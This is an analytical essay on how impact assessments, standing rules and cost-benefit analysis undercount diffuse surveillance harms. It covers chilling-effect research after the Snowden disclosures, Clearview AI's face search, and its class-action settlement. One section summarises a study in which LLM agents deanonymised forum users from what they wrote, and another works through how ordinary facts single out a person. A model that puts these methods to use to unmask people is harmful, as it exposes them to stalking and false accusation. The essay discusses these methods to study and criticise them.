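# Diffuse collective harms and how AI risk assessments undercount them

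## Harms that everyone shares, and the tools meant to count them

A diffuse harm affects so many people that no single person's share of it is large or easy to prove. In a city with polluted air, for example, every resident breathes a little soot, but hardly anyone can trace a cough to a particular chimney. Surveillance and artificial intelligence (AI) can also cause diffuse harms.

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful speech, reading, association or protest because they think someone may watch or punish them. For example, a man who wants to read about a banned political group closes the page when he remembers that someone may be logging his searches. People can also lose anonymity in public. A woman crossing a crowded square can now be identified by a camera linked to facial recognition software, when some years ago no stranger could have named her. She has lost some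 of her anonymity whether or not anyone ever looks her up. Trust erodes too, as when a voter dismisses a genuine recording of a minister taking a bribe because such recordings are easy to fake. Thomas and Bartolo (2022), in *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*, note that disinformation also affects people who never use social media.

### Whose harm it is

In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) sorted the harms of AI by whose interest they damage. Harm here means a wrongful setback to an interest, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Joel Feinberg. If a biased facial recognition system leads the police to discriminate against a person of colour, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group, in this case all the people of colour subjected to the system, even if they are strangers to one another. Societal harm is damage to an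 interest held by society as a whole. Everyone, whatever their colour and whether or not the system scans them, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Smuha distinguishes this from each person's own interest in not suffering discrimination.

The example makes the line between collective and societal harm look firmer than it is. If everybody shares the interest in equal treatment, one could say that each person holds a small piece of it, which would make the societal harm a very large collective one. Jun-E Tan, in a 2023 blog post for the London School of Economics, also thought the distinction needed clarifying, and suggested drawing society as dots joined by lines, with the dots as people and the lines as the ties between them. Individual and collective harms damage the dots, while societal harm damages the lines, including those between people who have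 suffered nothing directly. This picture fits trust very well, but it fits the rule of law less obviously, since courts and offices are not ties between people.

Thomas and Bartolo ask whether treating disinformation as a societal harm also gives governments a pretext for silencing dissent. The worry has some force, because when a harm has no identifiable victim, nobody can contradict the government by denying that they were harmed.

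Smuha gave three reasons why people seldom challenge harms like these. The knowledge gap problem is that AI systems are opaque, so people often do not know that a system has harmed them, and those who suspect it struggle to prove the cause. The threshold problem arises when people do know, but their own loss is too small to justify a challenge. The egocentrism problem is that a person may consent to the practice in return for some personal gain, such as a free service, and so give up the right that would have stopped it. That consent does not protect third parties, even though a company can use data about one person to target another. Thomas and Bartolo borrow the writer Maciej Ceglowski's phrase "ambient privacy" for what such bargains leave out, which is privacy as a quality of the surroundings that no individual owns or can sign away.

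However, someone who decides that a loss is not worth a lawyer's fee may be right that it is small. Whether the loss can therefore be ignored depends on whether tiny losses add up to a significant harm.

### Whether a tiny harm is a harm

Feinberg called one version of the problem accumulative harm. As Kernohan reports the definition in *Rights against Polluters*, this is harm to a person that many people's actions cause together, when no single action would be enough. No single car emits enough exhaust to hurt anybody, but the exhaust of many cars can reach an unhealthy level. Kernohan argued that individual rights cannot justify protecting people against harms that are both public and accumulative, and that pollution rules should instead aim to prevent harm to people's interests.

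The car example ends with a harm someone can notice, a cough. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considered a harder case, in which nobody can perceive the effect of any single act. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, in pain from thirst, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a shared cart. Each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint. Suppose the cart already holds a hundred pints, and no man can notice the difference any further pint makes. If imperceptible effects never count, none of the remaining nine hundred people has any reason to pour. Yet together they would raise each man's ration from a tenth of a pint to a full pint.

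Parfit then asked what one must give up to avoid that result. Suppose that pain cannot get better or worse by an amount too small for the sufferer to notice, and that "at least as bad as" is transitive, so if B is at least as bad as A, and C at least as bad as B, then C is at least as bad as A. Each man's thirst must then be at least as bad with 101 pints in the cart as with 100, at least as bad with 102 as with 101, and so on up to 1,000. It follows that a man who drinks a whole pint is no better off than a man who drinks a tenth of one. That is absurd, so one of the assumptions must be false. Parfit rejected the first and concluded that imperceptible harms and benefits exist. Anyone who rejects transitivity instead must still accept that acts which individually make nobody's pain worse can make it worse together.

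The conclusion is weaker than it may seem, as Parfit acknowledged. He granted that an imperceptible benefit is plausibly no benefit at all. He also imagined a torturer who presses a button that imperceptibly worsens the pain of a thousand victims. When a thousand torturers do this, the victims suffer severely and each torturer plainly acts wrongly. When only one does it, Parfit was inclined to call the act wrong, but he knew many people who disagreed, so he preferred to rest the case on what groups do together. A company that is one of hundreds slightly reducing the same people's anonymity through surveillance resembles one of the thousand torturers, while a company that does so alone resembles the single torturer, about whom intuitions differ.

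A more basic objection is that a loss nobody ever notices is no loss. On the classical utilitarian view described in The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, only felt experience matters, so someone who never learns that a desire went unfulfilled has not been harmed. The objection applies more strongly to some of the three opening examples than to others. The man who closed the page knows that he did, but the woman in the square may never find out about the camera. If she doesn't, and nothing further comes of it, she is no worse off on this view.

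Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agreed with Parfit that tiny effects on many people count, but thought he had made the case needlessly hard by using pain as the model of harm. People's interests can be damaged without their knowing it, and a dangerous chemical can enter the body painlessly. Shrader-Frechette proposed asking whether an act raises the risk that someone faces. That is probably the best available answer for the woman in the square, who feels nothing but whom a stalker could now find more easily. However, estimating risk requires monitoring that often does not take place. Officials can also reply that the other exposures needed to cause an illness never happened. Shrader-Frechette's example is the roughly 400,000 US servicemen exposed to fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962. Thousands of them or their survivors filed claims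 for injuries and deaths, and at the time of writing courts had awarded benefits to ten.

### Named victims and statistical ones

A popular explanation for the neglect of diffuse harms is that people sympathize with individuals but not with statistics. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, reported that donors give more to an identifiable victim than to statistical ones. People who were taught about this discrepancy gave less to the identifiable victim and no more to the statistical ones.

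The finding has not held up well. FORRT's entry for *Sympathy and callousness*, in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, a failed one by Maier and colleagues (2024) with an estimated effect of zero. Vu, Molho and colleagues (2024), in *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, ran two experiments with 3,671 participants and found that, when givers knew what their choice would do, an identified child received no more than an unidentified one. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) reports five experiments in which identified victims stirred stronger feelings but did not raise donations. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, describes a review by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam that reached the same conclusion, perhaps partly from the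 same experiments. Raiyan (2026), though, in *Narrative over Numbers*, a study of the effect in language models, still calls it "one of the most robust findings in moral psychology".

If sympathy explains so little of what people give, it is a poor explanation for what institutions leave out. Rules of proof seem to explain those omissions better. *Beyond Tort* (Lin, 2005) cites an estimate that fine particles from US power plants cause nearly 24,000 deaths a year. Lin expected the companies to compensate few of the victims, if any. Everyone agrees that a death is a serious harm, but it is hard to show which deaths the particles caused.

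### What each tool needs before it can count a harm

The people responsible for a project draw up an impact assessment before or during the work to list its likely harms and the measures against them. Which harms it can count depends on its subject. An environmental impact assessment in the European Union (EU) covers significant effects on the environment, and members of the public may comment without showing that the project would hurt them, which is one reason Smuha looked to environmental law for a model. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is narrower. European and British law requires one when an organisation plans to use personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. It focuses on risks to individuals, above all those whose data the organisation handles. An assessor can easily miss a person who stays away from a demonstration because of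 the cameras, since that person has left no data in the system.

Standing rules decide who may bring a case to court, and in the US and Europe they generally require a person with a grievance of their own. In a US federal court, a plaintiff must show an injury in fact, meaning a harm that is concrete, particular to the plaintiff, and actual or imminent. Even a wrongful charge of a few cents can be enough, but a general unease about being watched is much harder to fit under this rule, however many people share it. Under European human rights law, the applicant must be a victim of the violation, a requirement called victim status. Smuha describes a similar pattern in EU law, where a challenger usually has to establish a breach of an individual right or a demonstrable harm to their own interests.

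Cost-benefit analysis adds up the gains and losses of a rule or project, in money where possible, to see whether it is worth having. In principle it is the best suited of the three tools to counting diffuse harm, because an analyst can add very small losses across very many people without anyone coming forward as a victim. In practice, losses without a price tend to be left out. Some philosophers also object to the adding itself. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, describes the view that morality concerns how people should relate to one another, so the real question about a risk is on what terms some people may impose it on others. The size of the total does not answer that question, since a large total may consist of trivial losses and a small one may include a ruined life.

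### A hypothetical calculation

As an example with invented figures, suppose a region of nine million people installs a camera network, and each resident loses a little anonymity they would have paid 50 cents a year to keep. The total loss is 9,000,000 × $0.50, or $4.5 million a year.

Suppose the assessor uses a common kind of grid, which rates each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for severity to the person affected, multiplies the two, and sets aside anything below 6. The loss of anonymity is certain, so it scores 5 for likelihood, but fifty cents is negligible to anyone, so it scores 1 for severity. The product is 5, and the assessor drops it. The same form lists a one-in-ten yearly chance that a leak will cost a single employee $20,000. That risk scores 2 for likelihood and 4 for severity, and its product of 8 keeps it in, although the expected loss is only $2,000 a year.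 The arithmetic is correct, but the form doesn't record how many people each risk affects.

The total in such a box can mislead as badly as the grid, even though adding it looks like the obvious repair and fits Parfit's remark that large numbers "roughly cancel out" the smallness of each effect. Suppose the 50 cents came from a survey of 1,000 residents, of whom 950 said they would pay nothing and 50 said they would pay $10. The average is 50 cents and the total is still $4.5 million, yet 95 percent of residents have lost nothing by their own account. The whole figure rests on 50 answers, and if half of those respondents named a sum only to register their annoyance, the true total is $2.25 million.

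Or suppose that 900 people, say those who used to meet journalists in the square, each lose $5,000 a year and everyone else loses nothing. The total is again $4.5 million and the average 50 cents, but this harm is not diffuse, because each of the 900 has a serious loss. The assessor would have caught that loss on the grid by rating it for them instead of for the average resident, and some of them might be able to sue.

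## Chilling effects after the Snowden disclosures

On 6 June 2013 the journalist Glenn Greenwald began publishing classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from nine technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook. The public also learned that a secret court had ordered phone companies to hand over continuous records of who was calling whom. The NSA had been collecting data of this kind for years, but many more people knew about it after the disclosures.

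This let researchers compare web traffic before and after the disclosures. If many people act like the man who closes the page about a banned group, traffic to such pages should have fallen that summer. Many scholars had doubted that chilling effects could be measured. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, notes that the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who wrote an early classic account of the subject, conceded in 1978 that its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable".

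### What theories of surveillance predict

The best-known prediction comes from Michel Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* (1975), which drew on the panopticon, a prison designed by Jeremy Bentham. A guard in a central tower can see into every cell, but the prisoners cannot see him, so they have to behave as if he is always watching. Foucault argued that people in this position end up policing themselves. Researchers can test part of this prediction, that people change their behavior when they come to believe someone may be watching, even if no one is. The claim about self-policing is harder to test because people who have already internalized the rules will not react to news of surveillance. If behavior had not changed in June 2013, a follower of Foucault could have argued that people were already censoring themselves.

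Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson argued in 2000 that the single watchtower was an outdated model of surveillance. Their "surveillant assemblage" is a loose collection of systems that shops, banks, hospitals and police forces run for their own purposes, and whose records are combined into a profile of each person. PRISM fits this description well, since the NSA drew on data that companies had gathered for other reasons. But the theory is mainly about where information goes, and can be checked by tracing the data. It makes no firm prediction about people who don't know the data are moving.

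In David Lyon's account of social sorting, surveillance puts people into categories that institutions then treat differently, as when border officers question some travellers for longer than others. This implies that surveillance burdens some groups more than others. Researchers can test this only indirectly by comparing how strongly different groups react to surveillance, because an agency can sort people who haven't noticed they are being watched.

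### Reading about terrorism on Wikipedia

The US Department of Homeland Security uses a list of keywords to monitor social media. Penney found usable English Wikipedia articles for 48 of the keywords under "terrorism", from "dirty bomb" to "Nigeria", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, 81 million in all. Average views fell 19 percent, from 2.78 million a month before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards, which is a large drop for 48 articles. Wikipedia then had about 500 million visitors a month, so the drop was roughly one view for every thousand visitors.

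A simple average can mislead if traffic was already rising or falling, so Penney also fitted a model of this form:

views = a + b × month + c × (1 after June 2013, otherwise 0) + d × months since June 2013

Here c is the sudden drop and d is the change in the trend. The estimated drop was 995,085 views, more than 30 percent of the total for May, and the trend did not change significantly. However, fighting between Israel and Hamas had raised views of the article on Hamas to 1.2 million in July 2014, from about 72,000 in an ordinary month. When Penney removed that article, the drop shrank to just under 25 percent, but the trend now reversed, from a gain of 41,421 views a month to a loss of 26,092. Removing the article was reasonable because the war plainly explains the spike, but the evidence for a lasting chill depends on that decision.

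Estimates of how much of the drop was due to surveillance depend on the comparison group. Total views of English Wikipedia fell by about 15 percent at the same point, leaving about 10 points to explain. Penney narrowed the terrorism group to the 30 articles that a panel of online raters considered most sensitive, and these fell by 26 percent. Articles about infrastructure, such as "Bridge", fell by 2 percent, but articles about domestic security agencies, the group closest in subject, fell by 19 percent. Penney calls this last drop statistically insignificant, although its p-value in the paper's table is 0.010, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a change about one time in a hundred. A correction for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the last reduces the security articles' drop to 7 percent, which is not statistically significant, and the terrorism articles' drop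 to 25 percent. Terrorism articles therefore fell by 7 points more than security articles before the correction and 18 points more after it.

Penney's model also assumes that a rise in traffic before June 2013 would have continued without the Snowden disclosures. By the model's estimate, views of the 30 sensitive articles had nearly doubled since January 2012. None of the comparison groups had risen like this, and the infrastructure articles were losing readers. If news events caused the rise and interest then faded for ordinary reasons, the model would count the fading as a chill. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, for instance, may have lifted traffic just before the disclosures. The model has no variable for terrorism news, so its results cannot rule this out.

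Penney suggested that the chilling effect might be permanent, but acknowledged that data ending in August 2014 could not establish this. The fitted trend cannot continue indefinitely, because it would bring the 30 articles to zero views in a little over four years. Penney also could not tell whether people who avoided Wikipedia were reading the same material elsewhere.

Later writers tend to drop these qualifications. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, states the chilling effect as fact. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) uses the research to answer US courts' doubts and describes a 20 percent drop immediately after the disclosures. That figure is close to the difference between the two long-run averages. Penney's estimates of the immediate drop were higher and, as the comparison groups show,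 much less certain.

### Google searches

Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used broader data, following 282 search terms through 2013 in the US and its ten largest trading partners. Some terms came from the Homeland Security list, others from Google's most popular searches of the year, and 101 from volunteers asked to suggest embarrassing topics. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get a person into trouble with the government, a friend, an employer or family. Marthews and Tucker then compared searches for each term before and after 6 June, controlling for differences between countries and for anything that affected all searches in a given week.

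On Google's index of search volume, terms with an above-average risk of trouble with the government fell by about two points relative to the other terms, and by more than three in the US. Marthews and Tucker call the overall effect roughly 10 percent, although two points on an average of 13 is closer to 15 percent. A later version with more data, covering 41 countries, put the fall at 4 percent, according to *Privacy online*. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) had already described the early result as small but definite, and called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a "wild exaggeration".

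The design has one clear advantage over Penney's. Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis for 2012, as if the disclosures had happened that June, and found no effect, so seasonal variation does not explain the drop in searches. Their check on news coverage is less useful. They controlled for the number of stories about Snowden and the NSA in each country and week, got estimates identical to three decimal places, and concluded that the media had not driven the effect. But this control could not have changed the estimates. The number of stories in a given country and week is the same for every search term, so it cannot explain why searches for some terms fell more than others. A useful control would have tracked news about the subjects of the searches, such as bombs and epidemics.

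Some people probably switched to other search engines instead of giving up their searches. Traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that does not track its users, rose after June 2013, but by the end of the year it was only 0.4 percent of Google's. That is too little to explain the fall in sensitive searches unless the people who switched had been making far more than their share of them.

The Google and Wikipedia results are only partly independent evidence, because both rely on the same event and draw on the same government list. Together they make a modest fall in sensitive reading and searching during 2013 quite likely, but they cannot establish how large the fall was or whether it lasted.

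### Experiments on speaking up

Experiments avoid the problem of competing news because researchers randomly assign who is prompted to think about surveillance. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* describes the best-known one, in which Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes against ISIS in Iraq. Some of them first read a warning that the NSA monitors what individual citizens do online. Stoycheff was testing the "spiral of silence", the theory that people who believe they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation, which makes their view look even rarer. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *Mass Surveillance Silences Minority Opinions* (2016), says that surveillance can strengthen this tendency.

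The effect varied among participants. According to Quartz, it was strong among the roughly two-thirds who thought the surveillance justified. In that group, people were more willing to speak if they believed most others agreed with them, and less willing if they believed they were in the minority. Stoycheff warned that surveillance could therefore silence minority views. But dividing 255 people by both their attitude to surveillance and their sense of public opinion leaves small groups, and commenting on a fictional post has no real consequences.

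*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports a larger experiment in Kazakhstan. In November 2023, 5,025 people there answered an online survey that included sensitive questions about domestic politics and geopolitics. Karpa reminded some of them that the government might see their online activity, and this group was 3.3 percentage points less likely to answer the sensitive questions. The drop was 6.1 points among people who regularly follow foreign media and 0.9 among those who do not. Karpa attributes the difference to well-informed people having a better idea of which answers are dangerous. This is some of the most direct evidence available because it measures answers that people actually withheld, but Kazakhstan jails dissidents, so the result may not apply to the United States.

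The best evidence from a democracy is a 2026 study, *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, in which Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks. Each prompt contained a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. In a randomly chosen 70 percent of cases, both mentioned the collection of personal data. For example, one ordinary article reported a new abortion ban in US states, while the surveillance version was about women deleting period-tracking apps because prosecutors might use the data. Participants then said how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the subject online. They could also search for information about it and, for some subjects, answer a personal question.

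Participants' comfort with sharing an opinion fell by an average of 0.17 points, on a scale from 1 to 5, after they read about data collection. The odds of being comfortable with a search fell by 13 percent, and with a personal question by 23 percent. Festic and colleagues describe these effects as small but think they are underestimates, because participants trusted the university and already lived with data collection every day.

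There are also reasons for caution in the other direction. The surveillance articles raised people's sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, about a quarter of the size of the drop in their comfort with sharing opinions. This suggests that the articles also reduced comfort in some other way, perhaps because a story about period-tracking apps describes a specific danger that would make any sensible reader careful. Comfort with sharing opinions also rose by about 0.23 points over the six weeks, more than a surveillance article reduced it. Participants who received more of these articles were not clearly more inhibited than those who received fewer, but most people received about 13 of the 19, which left little variation to compare. The results are much stronger evidence of a brief reaction to a reminder than of a lasting change in behaviour.

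Neither Karpa nor Festic and colleagues tested facial recognition or AI that reads messages and flags the people who wrote them, so their experiments don't show whether AI monitoring chills people more than older kinds of monitoring do. It might, because people who assumed no official would get round to reading their searches have less reason to assume so when software can read them all. It might also have less effect than expected if people have stopped noticing that they are monitored.

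### What people report, and what they leave unsaid

Surveys produce much larger numbers than traffic data do. In a late 2013 survey of members of PEN, the writers' organisation, 28 percent of respondents said they had censored themselves because of the disclosures. In a Pew survey, 18 percent of Americans who knew about the programmes said they had changed their email use at least somewhat, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Snowden leaks lead Americans to scale back online activity, survey finds* (2015). Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017) reports that, in response to one of Penney's hypothetical scenarios, 81 percent of internet users agreed that they would be more careful about what they said online.

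Surveys can overstate chilling effects, because people can easily say they would be careful without changing what they do, and writers who felt strongly were probably more likely to return PEN's questionnaire. Surveys can also understate the effects, since people who fear surveillance may not admit it to a stranger on the telephone.

Survey results also differ on who holds back. Penney found a greater effect on women and younger people, which would fit Lyon's view that surveillance burdens some people more than others. Festic and colleagues found that women, older people and the less educated were less comfortable online to begin with, but saw no consistent sign that reminders of data collection affected them more.

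Interviews can reveal effects that page counts miss, such as meetings that were never called or friends people stopped phoning. Murray and colleagues published qualitative research of this kind from Uganda and Zimbabwe in 2024. It is especially useful in countries where people may have good reason to fear the state, though interviews cannot establish how common an experience is. In Switzerland, Festic and colleagues held focus groups with 33 of their participants, who all reported adjusting what they did online. Some described having second thoughts and slightly changing their wording, which traffic logs would not record.

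Several studies have found little or no chilling effect. Festic and colleagues list three from 2024. After Germany passed a law against online hatred, researchers examined more than seven million Facebook comments and found a slight rise in deletions but no other sign of self-censorship. A survey of 504 people in Hong Kong found that the national security law had no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. The government's opponents feared the law more, but they responded by guarding their privacy and became more active. Teaching 500 Austrian students, most of them women, about data collection did not significantly change their behaviour. The Hong Kong result is the most surprising because the threat there was real, but the survey may have missed frightened people, who are less likely to answer questions about politics.

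Even a perfect count of lost page views would not measure the harm, because some of the missing readers were probably only curious and lost very little, while others may have been researching an article or deciding how to vote. Festic and colleagues also point out that withholding personal information can be a considered response to a real risk, and it would be odd to count all of that caution as harm.

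### Fear of punishment or pressure to conform

Schauer described a chilling effect as a form of deterrence, in which people hold back from lawful acts because the law is uncertain and they fear its penalties. Penney doubted that this could explain the Wikipedia results, since there was no evidence that anyone had been prosecuted for reading an encyclopedia. The legal scholar Daniel Solove offered a broader explanation, in which people also fear embarrassment, leaks, or a label such as "deviant". Solove compared chilling effects to pollution because they damage a shared environment as well as upsetting particular people.

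In later work, Penney developed this into a rival account based on conformity. On this account, people who feel watched become more conscious of how others would judge them, and when they are unsure what is acceptable, they move towards what others do. Surveillance would therefore change what people say as well as how much they say, and it would favour opinions that are already dominant.

Stoycheff's result fits the conformity account well, since participants who thought they were in the majority became more willing to speak, which fear of punishment alone would not predict. Marthews and Tucker's results are mixed. In the US, searches that might cause trouble with the government fell, while those that might only cause trouble with a friend did not, which is consistent with fear of the state. In the other ten countries, both kinds fell. In Kazakhstan, the people who held back most were those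 best placed to know the risks, which again suggests fear. The two motives can operate together, but the conformity account is harder to refute, because both silence and speech can count as evidence for it unless researchers establish the norm beforehand.

The difference matters for remedies. If people fear punishment, a credible promise of safety should get them to speak again, but a person who is conforming may stay quiet even when he knows that nobody will punish him. Karpa's experiment came close to testing this. A third group of respondents read an assurance that encryption would keep their answers confidential. They were no more willing to answer than people who had read nothing of the kind, though they may not have believed the assurance.

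## Clearview AI and the loss of anonymity

A promise of confidentiality, like the one in the Kazakh experiment, protects people only if nobody can find out who they are by other means. The New York company Clearview AI sells software that can identify a stranger from a photograph. Judge Hamilton (2026) described how it works in a US appeals court ruling, *In re: Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*. The company copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and uses AI to turn each face into a "facial vector", a set of numbers describing its geometry. When a customer uploads a picture, the software finds other photographs of the same face and links to the pages they came from. Those pages may include the person's name, and sometimes their friends, religion or politics.

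Clearview's database holds more than 60 billion images, according to the National Law Review. That is about seven for every person alive, though some people will have hundreds and others none. Early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in security footage. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, and its customers since then have been government agencies and their contractors. In September 2026, Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that Clearview was testing a tool that matches a face and then looks for the person's possible addresses, employers and associates.

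Most people in the database will probably never be searched for, but searching for them would now take much less work. An officer who wanted to identify a woman in a crowd once had to show her picture around or follow her home, and would seldom have bothered. Now the officer can upload a photograph. Her anonymity, once protected by the effort of finding her, now depends on the rules for officials and whether they follow them. Under Shrader-Frechette's argument, if nobody ever looks her up, the only harm to her would be the higher risk.

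### Why anonymity is shared

A person's anonymity set is everyone who, as far as an observer can tell, could be that person. If readers of an anonymous letter know only that the writer lives in a village of 800 people, her anonymity set is those 800 people. Each yes-or-no answer that halves the set supplies one bit of information, so singling out one person among eight takes three bits (eight, four, two, one). In general, singling out one person among N takes log2(N) bits, which is just under 33 bits for a world population of about 8.3 billion.

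A fact that is true of a fraction p of people supplies −log2(p) bits of identifying information, so ordinary facts add up quickly. Suppose a woman complains about her employer on a forum under a false name and, over several months, mentions five facts about herself. The fractions here are invented but realistic.

| What she mentions | Share of people it fits | Bits | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
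| Lives in a city of one million | 1 in 8,300 | 13.0 | 1,000,000 |
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 500,000 |
| Has her birthday on 14 March | 1 in 365 | 8.5 | 1,370 |
| Works as a nurse | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 14 |
| Sings in a choir | 1 in 20 | 4.3 | 0.7 |

The total is just over 33 bits. On average, 0.7 other people in the city would fit all five facts by coincidence, so there is about an even chance that she is the only match. Another detail would probably be enough to single her out.

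The table treats the facts as unrelated, but some are linked. Most nurses are women, so a reader who already knows that she is a nurse learns very little from her sex. If nine in ten of the city's nurses are women, the last figure rises from 0.7 to 1.2. Unusual combinations have the opposite effect, so a male nurse's sex would reveal more about his identity than the table suggests.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known results of this kind. Latanya Sweeney calculated that ZIP code, birth date and sex single out 87 percent of Americans. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that knowing where a person was at four different times is enough to single out 95 percent of people in a set of mobile phone records. Sweeney's figure is high because an 80-year span contains about 58,000 combinations of sex and birth date,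 so in a ZIP code of 8,000 people most residents share theirs with nobody. The exact number is open to dispute, and Philippe Golle recalculated it from census data in 2006 and got 63 percent.

A face can supply nearly all the bits needed to identify someone if there is an index to look it up in. The index can also reduce the anonymity of people who are not in it, because naming the people around them leaves fewer candidates. Suppose that one of 1,000 people at a demonstration passed a document to a journalist. An investigator runs photographs of the crowd through a face search, names 990 of them, and establishes that none of the 990 was near the journalist. The other ten have never put a picture online, yet their anonymity set has shrunk from 1,000 to 10, a loss of 6.6 bits.

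### Identifying people from what they write

People often let slip facts like those in the nurse example, but putting them together used to take an investigator hours for each person. Lermen and colleagues tested whether large language models could do it cheaply. They reported precision, the share of the system's identifications that are correct, and recall, the share of identifiable people whom it correctly identifies. A system that makes no identification when its confidence is low will have higher precision and lower recall.

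The researchers mostly avoided unmasking people who had chosen to be anonymous. Their first test covered 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had openly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web access a description of each person. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, a recall of 67 percent at 90 percent precision. The test cost between $1 and $4 per person.

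The second test matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The models found 45 percent of the matches at 99 percent precision, while an older statistical method found 0.1 percent. Results were much weaker for people who revealed less about themselves. When the researchers split Reddit users' posts about films into two sets and tried to rejoin them, the models found only 8.5 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision. That share ranged from 3 percent for users who had mentioned one film in both sets to 48 percent for those who had mentioned ten or more, roughly as the arithmetic of bits would predict.

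The most realistic test used interviews with scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some details to protect the participants. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly. The only way to confirm these matches was to compare the transcripts with the scientists' public records.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for the internet at large, because people who link their accounts to their real names probably weren't trying very hard to hide. But newer models would probably do better on the same tests.

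The researchers' data are too limited to support their estimate that the models would still reach 9 percent recall at 90 percent precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. Among ten million accounts, 1,000 would have a match, and the models would find 90 of them. But if the models also put a wrong name to just one in 5,000 of the remaining accounts, they would make about 2,000 false identifications, and precision would be about 4 percent. The researchers tested only 5,000 accounts that had no match, too few to rule out an error rate that low. Someone who used these methods to search a whole platform might therefore accuse far more innocent people than they unmasked, which is a different harm from lost anonymity and arguably a worse one.

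### Collective value and small losses

The political scientist Priscilla Regan argued in *Legislating Privacy* (1995) that privacy had fared badly in the US Congress because its defenders presented it as an individual right, and one person's wish to be left alone looks small beside society's interest in catching criminals. Regan argued that privacy is a social interest too. Nearly everybody wants some of it, and democracy depends on it, for example in the secret ballot. Privacy also has what Regan called collective value, because technology and markets make it hard for any one person to have it unless everyone has a similar minimum.

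The ten demonstrators show how this can happen. But collective value does not settle how high the minimum should be, and safety from crime is also something people largely have together or not at all. Regan's argument puts a social interest on both sides of the scale, which is fairer to privacy than the usual comparison, but it leaves the weighing to be done. (Economists would call the demonstrators' loss an externality and try to put a price on it.)

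Some legal scholars think the law misses such losses for another reason. They call a use of technology a "privacy nick" if it makes people slightly more exposed but carries little risk of immediate harm, and a "chop" if the risk is serious and immediate. Face recognition at the door of one grocery shop is a nick, while using a face search engine to stalk somebody is a chop. The law has some success against chops but mostly ignores nicks. Yet courts often decide what counts as a violation by asking what people reasonably expect, so each nick that people get used to makes a court less likely to treat the next one as a violation.

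Part of this argument is hard to dispute, since a test based on expectations of privacy offers little protection once those expectations have fallen. The weaker part is the assumption that getting used to something is a kind of damage. People may have stopped objecting to security cameras because the cameras did them no harm. Clearview's history is mixed evidence. When The New York Times exposed the company in January 2020, lawsuits and public anger followed, and people resigned to being watched would not have reacted that way. But the database, which held about three billion images then, has since grown twentyfold.

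In *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited* (2026), the UK Supreme Court must decide whether data protection claims have to reach a "threshold of seriousness". The case concerns 432 current and former police officers whose pension administrator posted their annual statements to out-of-date addresses. The court had not ruled by October 2026. If there is a threshold, most small data harms will presumably not qualify for compensation.

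### A settlement paid in shares

Illinois avoids the problem of valuing small losses by setting damages in advance. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act, as Hamilton explains, a company owes $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. After the New York Times article, people in several states sued Clearview, and a federal court in Illinois handled the cases together. The plaintiffs sought to represent everyone in the United States whose face data was or had been in the database, with separate subclasses for residents of Illinois, California, New York and Virginia, who had stronger claims under their state laws.

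Fixed damages make a diffuse harm easy to count, but the total can be more than any defendant could pay. If all of Illinois's roughly 12.7 million residents are in the database, their claims total at least $12.7 billion. Clearview was valued at about $225 million in January 2024, and the mediator in the case said the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions.

The lawyers therefore agreed on a payment equivalent to 23 percent of the company, then worth about $51.75 million, due if Clearview went public, merged or was sold. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake, or demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. Schaack (2025), in *Injury Equity*, calls this new kind of deal a "future stakes settlement". Each class member in Illinois would get ten shares of the fund, each member in the other three states five, and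 everyone else one.

If all 340 million US residents were class members and filed claims, there would be about 727 million shares, each worth roughly 7 cents before lawyers' fees. An Illinois resident would get about 71 cents, a Californian 36 cents and a Texan 7 cents. Usually only a small fraction of a class files claims. If 1 percent did so here, the amounts would be about $71, $36 and $7. Claimants could also get nothing if Clearview failed before the payout.

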